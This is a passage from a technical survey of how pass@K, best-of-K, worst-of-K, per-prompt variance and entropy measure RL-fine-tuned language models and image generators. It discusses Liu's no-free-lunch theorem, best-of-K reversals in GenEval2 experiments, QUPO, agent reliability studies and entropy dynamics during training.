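Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that under certain assumptions any gain in pass@1 must make some prompt harder for the generator. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on checkable answers.) Liu assumes a fixed list of solution strategies that all prompts share. The generator picks a strategy at random according to a set of weights, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each prompt. Training changes only the weights, multiplying each by e^(τf) and then rescaling them to add up to 1, where f is the strategy's average success over all prompts and τ is the amount of training.

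The main assumption, exclusive specialisation, is that for each strategy there are some prompts that only it can solve. Because the weights add up to 1, raising one means lowering another, and the model becomes less likely to solve the prompts that depend on the lowered strategy. Liu also proves a version in which other strategies may occasionally solve those prompts.

A loss on one prompt doesn't have to cause a crossover. Suppose strategy A always solves three of four prompts, strategy B always solves only the fourth, and training raises A's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8.

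| Stage | Weight on A | Weight on B | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.987 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.995 |
| End | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.958 |

By the middle stage, B's prompt has become harder, as the theorem requires, but the model does better than the original at every K. B's prompt had been the easiest, and the model improved on the three hardest. Further training keeps raising pass@1 but makes B's prompt harder than any prompt was at the start, so the final model does worse than the original from K = 5 onward.

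Under Liu's second assumption, fine coverage, only strategies with below-average success can solve the base model's hardest prompts. Together with exclusive specialisation, this guarantees a crossover at some K. Fine coverage holds if we treat the middle stage as the base model, because only B can solve the hardest prompt, but it doesn't hold at the start, when A solves the three hardest prompts.

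Liu proves that if every prompt had its own set of weights, idealised training would never lower any prompt's success rate. Success rates fall when rewards on one prompt change shared weights that another prompt relies on. This could also contribute to Yang's locked prompts, since one network answers all of them, but neither Liu nor Yang traces a particular locked prompt to rewards earned on others.

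The result holds only if specialisation is strong. In one of Liu's counterexamples, each of three strategies is best on a different one of three prompts, but one strategy is nearly as good as the other two on their prompts. Moving all the weight to that strategy can raise pass@1 without making any prompt harder.

Liu makes no claim about any specific language model beyond what published curves show. The proof doesn't establish that real models have exclusive strategies, or that the hardest prompts depend on weak ones. It also assumes that the list of strategies and their success rates are fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that learns a new method or gets better at an old one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore depends on an assumption that much of the debate is about. Wang and colleagues' 33-to-1 result doesn't contradict the theorem,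 because the loss on some prompt could be too small to notice in 256 tries and the guaranteed crossover can come at any K, however large. But a crossover that only appears after millions of tries would hardly matter when choosing a model.

An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* shows how much can depend on the assumption that training only reweights whole solutions. It combined a 4-billion-parameter base model with its GRPO-trained version token by token. The base model wrote most of each solution, and the trained model supplied a token only where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. On 120 AIME problems, this combination scored 18.4% at K = 1, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and 67.5% at K = 256, against 61.4% for the trained model. Mixing complete solutions from the two models, in proportions that gave the same pass@1 as the token-level combination, scored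 61.45% at K = 256. The token-level combination therefore kept nearly all of the gain on a single try and solved about seven more problems at K = 256 than the trained model or the mixture of complete solutions. It required running both models for every token.

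## Do the metrics disagree for image generators with graded rewards?

The metrics disagree on some tasks. When Wang and Ying tested fine-tuned image generators on prompts that combine several objects, the generator with the highest mean reward had a lower best-of-K reward than its own base model once K passed about a dozen. On two other tasks, rendering text and matching people's preferences, the fine-tuned generators beat the base model at every K. The results differ because training moved different parts of the reward distribution on different tasks, which graded rewards make visible.

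### Three tasks, three patterns

Wang and Ying compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with versions of it fine-tuned by four methods. FlowGRPO adapts GRPO to this kind of image generator, GRPO-Guard and AWM also use GRPO's group-based credit, and DiffusionNFT has a different update rule. All four reward each image separately, so their objective is mean reward. Wang and Ying used public checkpoints for some methods and trained the others with the official code. They tested every generator on harder prompts than those used in training, drew 128 images per prompt, and selected the image with the highest evaluation reward. They included AWM only in the composition task.

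| Task | Training reward | Test | Gain over the base model as K grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | GenEval, which uses an object detector | GenEval2, which uses a vision-language model | Shrinks, then turns negative |
| Text rendering | Similarity between the requested text and the text that software reads in the image | Same measure, with longer texts, mostly in complex scenes | Shrinks but stays positive |
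| Human preference | PickScore, a learned preference score | HPSv2, another learned preference score | Stays about the same |

At K = 128, the best image comes from the top 0.54% of the reward distribution half the time, so changes there affect the best-of-K score most. On the composition task, training improved most of the distribution but made the very top worse, so the base model overtook the fine-tuned ones as K grew.

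For text rendering, the reward is 1 minus the share of characters that would have to change. A nine-letter text with one wrong letter scores 0.89. The fine-tuned generators scored higher at every quantile of the reward distribution, but their advantage was small near the top because the reward cannot exceed 1.

On the preference task, the improvement was about as large at the top of the distribution as elsewhere. If training raises every reward by the same amount, it raises best-of-K by that amount at every K. A change of style across all images could do this, though Wang and Ying didn't test that explanation. On this task, the gain in mean reward is a good estimate of the gain in best-of-K at K = 128.

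### The ranking on GenEval2

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 800 prompts built from simple parts called atoms, such as objects, attributes, counts and relations. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms. There are 100 prompts for each number of atoms from 3 to 10. A vision-language model answers one question about the image for each atom, and the reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. One missing atom therefore lowers the reward sharply but doesn't reduce it to zero.

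The table shows Wang and Ying's results for generators that all use a guidance scale of 4.5. Their method, QUPO, trains generators on best-of-k scores for several values of k.

| Generator | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1804 | 0.3365 | 0.4978 | 0.5679 | 0.6850 |
| FlowGRPO (official checkpoint) | 0.2351 | 0.3727 | 0.5067 | 0.5662 | 0.6664 |
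| GRPO-Guard | 0.2395 | 0.3644 | 0.4883 | 0.5448 | 0.6436 |
| QUPO | 0.2287 | 0.3841 | 0.5333 | 0.5962 | 0.7000 |

GRPO-Guard ranks first at K = 1 and last at K = 128. FlowGRPO and QUPO pass it by K = 4, and the base model passes it between K = 8 and K = 16. FlowGRPO falls behind the base model between K = 16 and K = 32. Someone who chose by mean reward would pick GRPO-Guard, which is the wrong method even for a product that generates only four images and keeps the best.

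The differences look smaller when expressed as numbers of tries. Based on interpolation between the reported values, the best of about two images from the base model matches a single image from GRPO-Guard, and the best of about 76 matches the best of 128 from GRPO-Guard.

DiffusionNFT and AWM generate images without guidance (a guidance scale of 1.0). Compared with the base model at that scale, DiffusionNFT falls behind between K = 16 and K = 32, and AWM between K = 32 and K = 64. When the base model uses a scale of 4.5, it is ahead of both by K = 4. But generating an image without guidance takes half as much compute, as Bhatnagar notes in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026). At equal compute, 8 images from the base model at 4.5 narrowly beat 16 from DiffusionNFT, and 16 narrowly beat 32 from AWM.

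### What a pass mark would hide

With graded rewards, two generators can swap ranks as K increases even on a single prompt, whereas with rewards of 0 or 1 this can happen only in averages over prompts.

Suppose that, for some prompt, a base model's images score 0.9 with probability 0.03 and 0.2 otherwise. After fine-tuning, they score 0.7 with probability 0.03 and 0.3 otherwise.

| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
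|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.221 | 0.312 |
| Best-of-128 | 0.886 | 0.692 |
| Pass@128, pass mark 0.25 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Pass@128, pass mark 0.6 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pass@128, pass mark 0.8 | 0.980 | 0 |

The base model overtakes the fine-tuned model on best-of-K at K = 14. No pass mark would show this crossover. At every K, the fine-tuned model leads with a mark of 0.25, the two models tie with 0.6, and the base model leads with 0.8.

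The choice of pass mark can also change which real generator scores higher at a given K. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared image generators with "distilled" versions, which learn to produce similar images in far fewer steps. With the standard pass mark, the original Z-Image model overtook its distilled version at K = 8. Raising the mark to 0.9 moved the crossover to K = 64.

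Wang and Ying's graded results avoid this problem, but they average the change at each position over all prompts. The average can be negative at the top because individual prompts lost their best images, or because some prompts improved throughout while others got worse throughout. The curves don't show which happened, but the 128 rewards saved for each prompt could be used to check.

### Simple and complex prompts

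On the simplest GenEval2 prompts, those with three or four atoms, all four standard methods raised mean reward substantially, but most of the gain over the base model disappeared as K grew. The base model probably produces a nearly perfect image for many of these prompts within 128 tries, so the fine-tuned models have little room to do better.

On prompts with nine or ten atoms, training barely changed mean reward, yet all four methods had lower best-of-K scores than their matching base models at K = 128. Wang and Ying's explanation is that good images for complex prompts are so rare that they affect only the extreme top of the reward distribution, and training on mean reward does little to preserve them.

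An image can get a high reward on a complex prompt without being correct. Suppose the scorer gives one missing atom a probability of 0.05 and every other atom 0.95. The reward is then 0.36 for a prompt with three atoms and 0.71 for one with ten. The base model's advantage on the hardest prompts could come partly from better near misses. Kamath and colleagues had people judge images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger model in the same family. Only 14.3% matched their prompts in every respect, while the average reward was 0.228. So a best-of-128 reward of 0.685 doesn't mean that the base model solves 68.5% of the prompts.

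### Training on several values of K

Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO) maximises a weighted sum of best-of-k for k from 1 to 16, with weights of 1/√k. It draws 24 images for each training prompt and credits each image according to how much including it raises the expected highest reward of a random subset. It otherwise follows the same procedure as FlowGRPO.

QUPO has a lower mean reward than GRPO-Guard and the official FlowGRPO checkpoint, but a higher best-of-K reward than both from K = 4 onward. The comparison with the official checkpoint isn't quite fair because its training budget was different. A FlowGRPO model trained with QUPO's budget scored 0.2190 at K = 1 and 0.6471 at K = 128, both lower than QUPO's scores.

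QUPO's lead over the base model still shrank, from 0.048 at K = 1 to 0.015 at K = 128, so the base model might overtake it at a larger K. On the 2,100 prompts of ConceptMix, another composition benchmark, QUPO led by 0.047 at K = 1, but the two were practically tied at K = 128, with 0.8559 for QUPO and 0.8543 for the base model. FlowGRPO was already slightly behind the base model there at K = 8.

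Wang and Ying varied the training objective to find out what produced the improvement.

| Training objective | K = 1 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1804 | 0.6850 |
| Mean reward only | 0.2068 | 0.6729 |
| Best-of-16 only | 0.1908 | 0.6946 |
| QUPO's mix | 0.2287 | 0.7000 |

Unlike GRPO, the mean-only version doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, but it still falls behind the base model at K = 128, so that division isn't necessary for a reversal. Training only on best-of-16 gets most of QUPO's improvement at K = 128 but little of its improvement at K = 1.

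QUPO's good mean reward depends partly on how strongly the reward drives training, as well as on the mix of k values. In another run, Wang and Ying divided all of QUPO's weights by about 2.8. Mean reward fell from 0.2287 to 0.2087, while best-of-128 stayed almost the same, at 0.7003.

Moving more of the weight to large k, with the total fixed, lowered mean reward from 0.2194 to 0.2048 and raised best-of-128 from 0.6920 to 0.7012. Selecting by mean reward would therefore give a different setting of the method than selecting by best-of-128.

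The reversal also appeared in BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images and can write out its reasoning before generating an image. Wang and Ying fine-tuned it with UniGRPO, a version of GRPO for such models, and generated 64 images per prompt. UniGRPO raised the mean reward on GenEval2, but its best-of-K score fell below the base model's by K = 4, and at K = 64 it was 0.6891 against the base model's 0.7166. QUPO avoided this loss, scoring 0.7177 at K = 64, but that is too close to the base model's score to count as a lead.

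### Other scorers, earlier checkpoints and diversity

The same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, both picked and judged the images, so a peculiarity of that model could in principle have caused the reversal. Wang and Ying repeated the test with InternVL3.5-8B in both roles, and then with Qwen3.5-9B as the picker and InternVL3.5-8B as the judge. FlowGRPO and GRPO-Guard fell behind the base model both times. The scorers aren't entirely independent, because, as Bhatnagar points out, InternVL3.5-8B contains a Qwen3 language model. They also answer the same questions about each atom, so they may miss the same mistakes.

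Kamath and colleagues found that the scorer ranks a correct image above an incorrect one about 94.5% of the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues scored images against the wrong prompts, and only 1 of 3,200 reached a reward of 0.3. Unrelated images are therefore unlikely to explain high best-of-K rewards. Images that nearly match the prompt are a bigger concern, and people would have to look at the chosen images to check for them.

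Overtraining is another possible explanation, since an earlier checkpoint did better at large K in Yue and colleagues' maths experiment. Wang and Ying tested earlier checkpoints of FlowGRPO and GRPO-Guard whose scores on GenEval, the training benchmark, matched QUPO's.

| Checkpoint | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1804 | 0.3365 | 0.6850 |
| FlowGRPO, earlier | 0.2039 | 0.3256 | 0.6322 |
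| GRPO-Guard, earlier | 0.2013 | 0.3150 | 0.5991 |

Both were behind the base model by K = 4, and both did worse at K = 128 than the later checkpoints of the same methods. Stopping training at this point would have made the problem worse, because the drop at large K had already happened and further training seems to have reversed some of it.

Wang and Ying also compared the images generated for the same prompt using LPIPS, a learned measure of the visual distance between two images. The average distance was 0.698 for the base model, 0.576 for FlowGRPO and 0.645 for QUPO. FlowGRPO's drop fits the idea that a loss of variety hurts best-of-K, but QUPO had a higher best-of-128 than the base model even though its images were also less varied. Variety in colours or backgrounds doesn't help if the reward depends only on whether the image contains the right objects in the right arrangement.

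### How widely does the reversal apply?

Reversals also occur without reinforcement learning. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared five distilled image generators with the originals on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. The distilled version led at K = 1 in all 20 comparisons, but the original overtook it at larger K in 16. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had its best mean reward on GenEval2 at a guidance scale of 7, but a scale of 3.5 was better after a few tries, and even 1.0 overtook 7 at larger K.

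In a more controlled experiment, they distilled the same FLUX.1-dev model with three different training objectives. Two of these train the student to produce images that collectively resemble a target set, and both students fell behind the original at large K. The third trains the student to follow the original's step-by-step path in fewer steps, and that student stayed ahead at every K tested. The training objective can therefore determine whether a gain at K = 1 persists at larger K, as it did for QUPO.

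The results also depend on the test prompts. Bhatnagar used pass/fail judges and 398 new prompts worded like those in GenEval, and found that FlowGRPO's public checkpoint led by 26.8 points at K = 1 and still led by 11.8 at K = 32. On GenEval2, which has longer prompts and graded rewards, FlowGRPO's official checkpoint was marginally behind by K = 32. According to Bhatnagar's summary, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that on GenEval itself, one image from its fine-tuned model matched or beat best-of-N from the base model.

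In Wang and Ying's study, only composition showed a reversal, and it's hard to say why. They kept the training reward and changed the prompts in the text-rendering test, but changed both in the composition and preference tests. The preference gain persisted under a new scorer, so a new scorer isn't enough to cause a reversal. Composition also has prompts on which good images are extremely rare, but Wang and Ying didn't vary that property within the other two tasks. They found the reversal with four methods on one model and a fifth on another. The small gaps between methods are less certain, because the confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the training seed.

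## What do variance and entropy add?

High per-prompt variance helps someone who can keep the best of several outputs and hurts someone who must use the first one. Variance and entropy can help explain why two generators differ, but neither shows which is better.

### Best-of-K and worst-of-K

Worst-of-K is the expected lowest reward among K independent outputs for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It matters when one bad output can do damage, as when an assistant handles the same kind of refund for thousands of customers. With rewards of 0 or 1, it equals the chance that all K outputs succeed, which is pᴷ for a prompt with success probability p. Many papers write this as pass^K, which is easy to misread as pass@K.

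| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| At least one of 8 tries succeeds | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| All 8 tries succeed | 0.60 | 0.004 |

Spread in the rewards raises best-of-2 above the mean by as much, on average, as it lowers worst-of-2 below it, because the higher and lower of two rewards have the same sum as the two rewards. For 0/1 rewards, that amount is the per-prompt variance.

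For normally distributed rewards, the symmetry holds at every K, and worst-of-K is the mean minus c_K standard deviations. Generators C and D from the earlier example both score about 0.771 at best-of-8, but C's worst-of-8 is 0.629 and D's is 0.429.

When rewards are skewed, generators with equal means and variances can differ in both their best and worst outputs. Generators P and Q had the same mean and variance, but P occasionally scored far above its usual level and Q occasionally far below. P's worst-of-8 was 0.400 and Q's was 0.184, and P's best outputs also scored higher than Q's. Judged by variance alone, the two generators would seem equally reliable.

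One can estimate worst-of-K from the outputs already drawn for best-of-K by reversing the weights, so that the lowest reward gets the largest weight. The eight rewards used earlier have a mean of 0.4625, a best-of-4 of 0.770 and a worst-of-4 of 0.180. If c of n outputs are correct, the unbiased estimate of all-K success (the probability that K sampled outputs are all correct) is C(c, K) / C(n, K).

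### Reliability over repeated runs

Low reward variance has been treated as a measure of safety, but a generator can also have low variance when most of its outputs are poor. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with simpler training methods and described low reward variance as desirable where a low-reward output carries a high risk. On one set of assistant dialogues, PPO had the lowest variance of the seven methods for which the paper reported it, 2.3 compared with 3.1 for the paper's preferred method. PPO also had the lowest win rate against reference answers, 32.0% compared with 64.1% for the preferred method.

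Their figure probably measures variance between prompts rather than between repeated runs. By default they evaluated with greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable token and so gives one output per prompt.

Recent work on agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools, measures repeated success directly. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt passed only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state. Two models with nearly the same mean ranked in opposite orders on the other two measures.

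| Model | Mean success | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

The published standard errors imply a per-prompt variance of about 0.04 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra would suit a company that lets the agent act unsupervised, while Kimi-K3 would suit someone who can run each task several times in a test copy of the records and recognise a correct result.

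The last column counts only tasks solved in all 20 attempts, which is stricter than the estimate Li, Ko and colleagues prefer. Their estimate, (c/20)²⁰, gives a task solved 19 times out of 20 a score of 0.36, while the unbiased estimate gives it zero. They chose it because the unbiased estimate can't distinguish between models on tasks that none of them solves every time, but their estimate is too high on average.

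Some of the variance also comes from the test. Another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently on each attempt, so an agent can fail on one attempt because the customer's reply was unhelpful.

The same team fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on separate tasks from the same environment. They didn't report all-K success for the fine-tuned model, but their means and standard errors are enough to work out the results for two tries.

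| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| Per-prompt variance | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| At least one of 2 tries succeeds | 0.650 | 0.708 |
| Both tries succeed | 0.384 | 0.508 |

Training raised the mean by 9 points, the chance of at least one success in two attempts by 6 and the chance of two successes by 12. So the gain in mean reward understates the benefit of this training run for someone who needs reliability and overstates it for someone who can choose between two attempts.

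Coding agents are also unreliable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than at least one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run, which makes such a gap impossible to see.

An agent can be consistent without being reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as getting the same result on repeated attempts, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. Variance falls when a task moves from "sometimes" to either "every time" or "never", but only the move to "every time" is an improvement.

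### Variance as a training signal

During training, variance determines how much a generator can learn from a prompt. GRPO needs rewards to vary within a group. For 0/1 rewards, the chance that all outputs in a group get the same reward depends on the success probability and the group size.

| Success probability | Group of 8 | Group of 32 | Group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
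| 0.1 | 43% | 3.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% | 7.6% |

A prompt that seems useless for training may therefore only need more samples. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Reinforce-Ada* for easy prompts as well as hard ones. In one of their tests, 35.3% of prompts had only correct answers when the model answered each prompt four times, but only 10.2% did when it answered each 256 times. Their method draws more outputs for prompts with low success rates, and models trained with it learned up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total number of samples.

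An idealised form of training shows why the amount of variance matters, not only whether there is any. It multiplies each output's probability by e^(τ × reward), where τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As τ increases, the mean reward for a prompt rises at a rate equal to the variance. On Generator B's prompts, with a variance of 0.25, increasing τ from 0 to 0.1 raises the mean by about 0.025. On a prompt with a success probability of 0.01, the same increase raises the mean by only about 0.001.

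*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models. The result applies to training that follows the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the starting model's per-prompt reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Because the bound is only a minimum, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

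A reward model can therefore rank every pair of outputs correctly and still work poorly for training. If it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the generator is likely to produce, shifting probability between them barely changes the expected reward. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where each output has its own adjustable probability, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found cases where training on an imperfect reward model with more variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

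GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so two outputs with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 get credits of −1 and +1, the same as two outputs with rewards of 0 and 1. This keeps updates large when variance is small, but it also magnifies differences that are only noise in the scorer.

High variance at the start of training gives a generator an opportunity to learn, and successful training reduces that variance. If training raises Generator B's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 on every prompt, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. When one of two trained generators has more variance on validation prompts, it may have learned less.

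### Token entropy and whole-output entropy

The entropy of one generation step is −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens and measured in nats. It is zero when one token is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when two tokens each have probability 1/2. Token entropy is usually the average of this entropy over all positions in a sample of outputs.

Whole-output entropy applies the same formula to complete outputs. It is −Σ π(o) ln π(o), where π(o) is the probability of output o and the sum covers every output the generator could produce. There are too many outputs to list, but the sum equals the expected value of −ln π(o) for an output sampled from the generator. One can therefore estimate it by sampling some outputs, adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, averaging the totals and reversing the sign.

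Estimating entropy by counting how often each output appears in the sample doesn't work for long texts. Eight long outputs will almost always all differ, which gives an estimate of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, whatever the true entropy.

Whole-output entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an output, so it depends on length as well as average token entropy. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, 500-token outputs have about 50 nats of whole-output entropy and 1,000-token outputs have about 100. A generator can lower its average token entropy by adding predictable text, such as a restatement of the question, while its whole-output entropy stays about the same. If training changes the length of outputs, the two measures can move in opposite directions.

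Temperature changes the token probabilities at each step, and so changes the entropy. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. It falls to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.56 at 2. Entropies are therefore comparable only at the same temperature, and they have to be calculated from the probabilities after the temperature adjustment.

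Entropy can reveal little about reward. One hypothetical generator gives a correct answer in fifty equally likely wordings. Another has only two possible outputs, one right and one wrong. The first has higher entropy, but only the second can give a wrong answer.

| Measure | Fifty wordings of one answer | One right and one wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-output entropy | 3.91 nats | 0.69 nats |
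| Mean reward | 1 | 0.50 |
| Per-prompt variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-8 | 1 | 0.996 |

Extra tries don't raise the high-entropy generator's score, but they nearly double the score of the low-entropy one. If all fifty wordings gave a wrong answer, every reward would be 0, but the entropy and variance would stay the same.

### Why training usually lowers entropy

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small update to one token changes the entropy of that step. Making a token more likely lowers the entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and raises the entropy if the probability is below e^(−H). Making a token less likely has the opposite effect.

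Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 nats, so the threshold is about 0.41. Rewarding the most likely token lowers the entropy, while rewarding either of the others raises it. GRPO compares each token with an average over all the tokens instead of this threshold, but in this example the entropy still moves in the same direction for each token.

GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an output. When the successful outputs consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, training makes those tokens more likely still, which lowers entropy. A rare solution that earns a reward can raise entropy. These effects would cancel out on average if credit were unrelated to how likely a token was.

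Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, describe the same narrowing in image generators. When training penalizes moving away from the base model, the ideal solution multiplies each image's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the image with the highest reward, if there is only one.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the same formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. Their relative probabilities don't change, so the objective doesn't favor one correct solution over another. When a language model trained on checkable answers comes to produce only one correct solution, something other than the objective must be the cause, such as which outputs the training program happens to sample or how updates to one output affect others.

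### How well does entropy predict performance?

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple law to training runs that had no special control of entropy:

performance = −a · e^H + b

H is the generator's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Under this law, a model improves by losing entropy, and its performance can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy.

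Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can improve without losing entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with GRPO and added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. The law is therefore not a general limit, though it may describe ordinary training well.

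They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

| Test set | Correlation with mean accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
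| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On four of the five maths sets, entropy correlates more strongly with pass@64 than with mean accuracy, as one would expect if variety helps mostly when there are many tries. But the sign of the correlation differs between tasks, and on IF-Eval it differs between the two measures. Entropy and accuracy both drift as training continues, so even a strong correlation such as −0.89 doesn't show that one affects the other.

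Jin and colleagues also trained the model on smaller sets of problems, chosen either at random or to resemble one another. The next table shows scores averaged over the five maths sets.

| Training problems | Token entropy | Mean accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2,538, random | 0.104 | 43.2% | 75.3% |
| 616, random | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |
| 616, similar | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |

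The two models trained on 616 problems have almost the same entropy, but their mean accuracy differs by 3.9 points. The one with the higher mean has the lower pass@64, and both have lower pass@64 than the two models with high entropy. This pattern isn't dependable, because another run, with an entropy of 0.086, scored only 72.0% at pass@64. These are also single runs, and the entropies come from the end of training while the accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint.

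### Measuring variety in the outputs

Researchers can also measure variety by comparing the outputs themselves. N-gram diversity is the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number. Jin and colleagues calculated this ratio for sequences of each length from one to five tokens and multiplied the five ratios together. The product followed entropy closely during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 across four settings of the entropy bonus. This supports using entropy as a guide to variety of wording, at least for this model. But n-gram diversity can also be high when the outputs all give the same answer in different words.

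*The Illusion of Diversity* argues that both kinds of entropy miss the variety that matters for problems with checkable answers. Token entropy can be high because the model spreads probability over several words when the choice between them doesn't affect the method it uses. Whole-output entropy covers all outputs, and there are far more wrong solutions than right ones, so the easiest way for a generator to raise it is to make more varied mistakes.

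The paper's experiments fit this argument. Training with a standard entropy bonus kept token entropy higher than GRPO did, but gave a slightly lower average pass@32 on six maths benchmarks (69.5% against 70.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 76.9% against 77.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one). The paper's own method, VEPO, gives a bonus only to correct outputs and scored 71.6% with the smaller model and 78.5% with the larger.

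VEPO's bonus is based on "effective entropy", which is −Σ π(o) ln π(o) summed over correct outputs only. Effective entropy isn't a pure measure of variety either. If a generator has a hundred equally likely correct outputs with a total probability of 0.2, its effective entropy is 1.24 nats. If training doubles the probability of each one, effective entropy rises to 2.21 nats, although the correct outputs are the same. Longer correct outputs also tend to increase it, because their probabilities are smaller.

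For this reason the paper counted solution strategies separately. It used 441 MATH-500 problems that both the GRPO and VEPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter model had solved at least eight times in 32 tries. For each problem, it compared eight correct solutions from each model, and a program grouped the solutions that used the same mathematical plan. VEPO averaged 2.68 strategies per problem and GRPO 2.31, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.24 to 0.50. Because both models contributed the same number of correct solutions, VEPO's higher accuracy can't explain the gap. When the program put two solutions in the same group, human annotators agreed 88% of the time.

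The opposite approach is to measure quality and variety together. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. They sampled 32 programs per task from each model. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on at least one input.

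Models trained on human preferences, especially by reinforcement learning, wrote programs that looked more alike than those of models trained only on example answers, and their valid programs included more duplicates. But so many more of their programs were valid that they still produced more distinct valid programs. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes 8 valid ones, all distinct, and the second writes 28, of which 14 are distinct. The second model's valid programs are less varied, but it gives the user six more distinct ones.

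The result depends on a low standard of quality, since a program that runs may still be pointless. It also depends on the kind of output. In creative writing, preference training made the wording more varied, but a language-model judge rated the stories as more alike in concept and theme. Scores combining variety with quality still went up, because the judge also gave the stories higher quality ratings.

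Image researchers often measure how much outputs differ by the distance between them in a learned representation. Liu, Li and colleagues compared methods at equal reward, which separates a loss of variety from the gain in reward that usually comes with it. Their method, which rewards differences between images generated for the same prompt, produced images that were 4% to 81% more diverse than those of competing methods at the same reward.

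### What can variance and entropy diagnose?

Variance and entropy are most informative together, and alongside the mean.

| Whole-output entropy | Per-prompt variance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The generator repeats one output, and the mean shows whether it is a good one |
| High | Near zero | The outputs differ in ways that don't affect the reward, or they all fail |
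| Low | High | A few choices decide whether the output is good |
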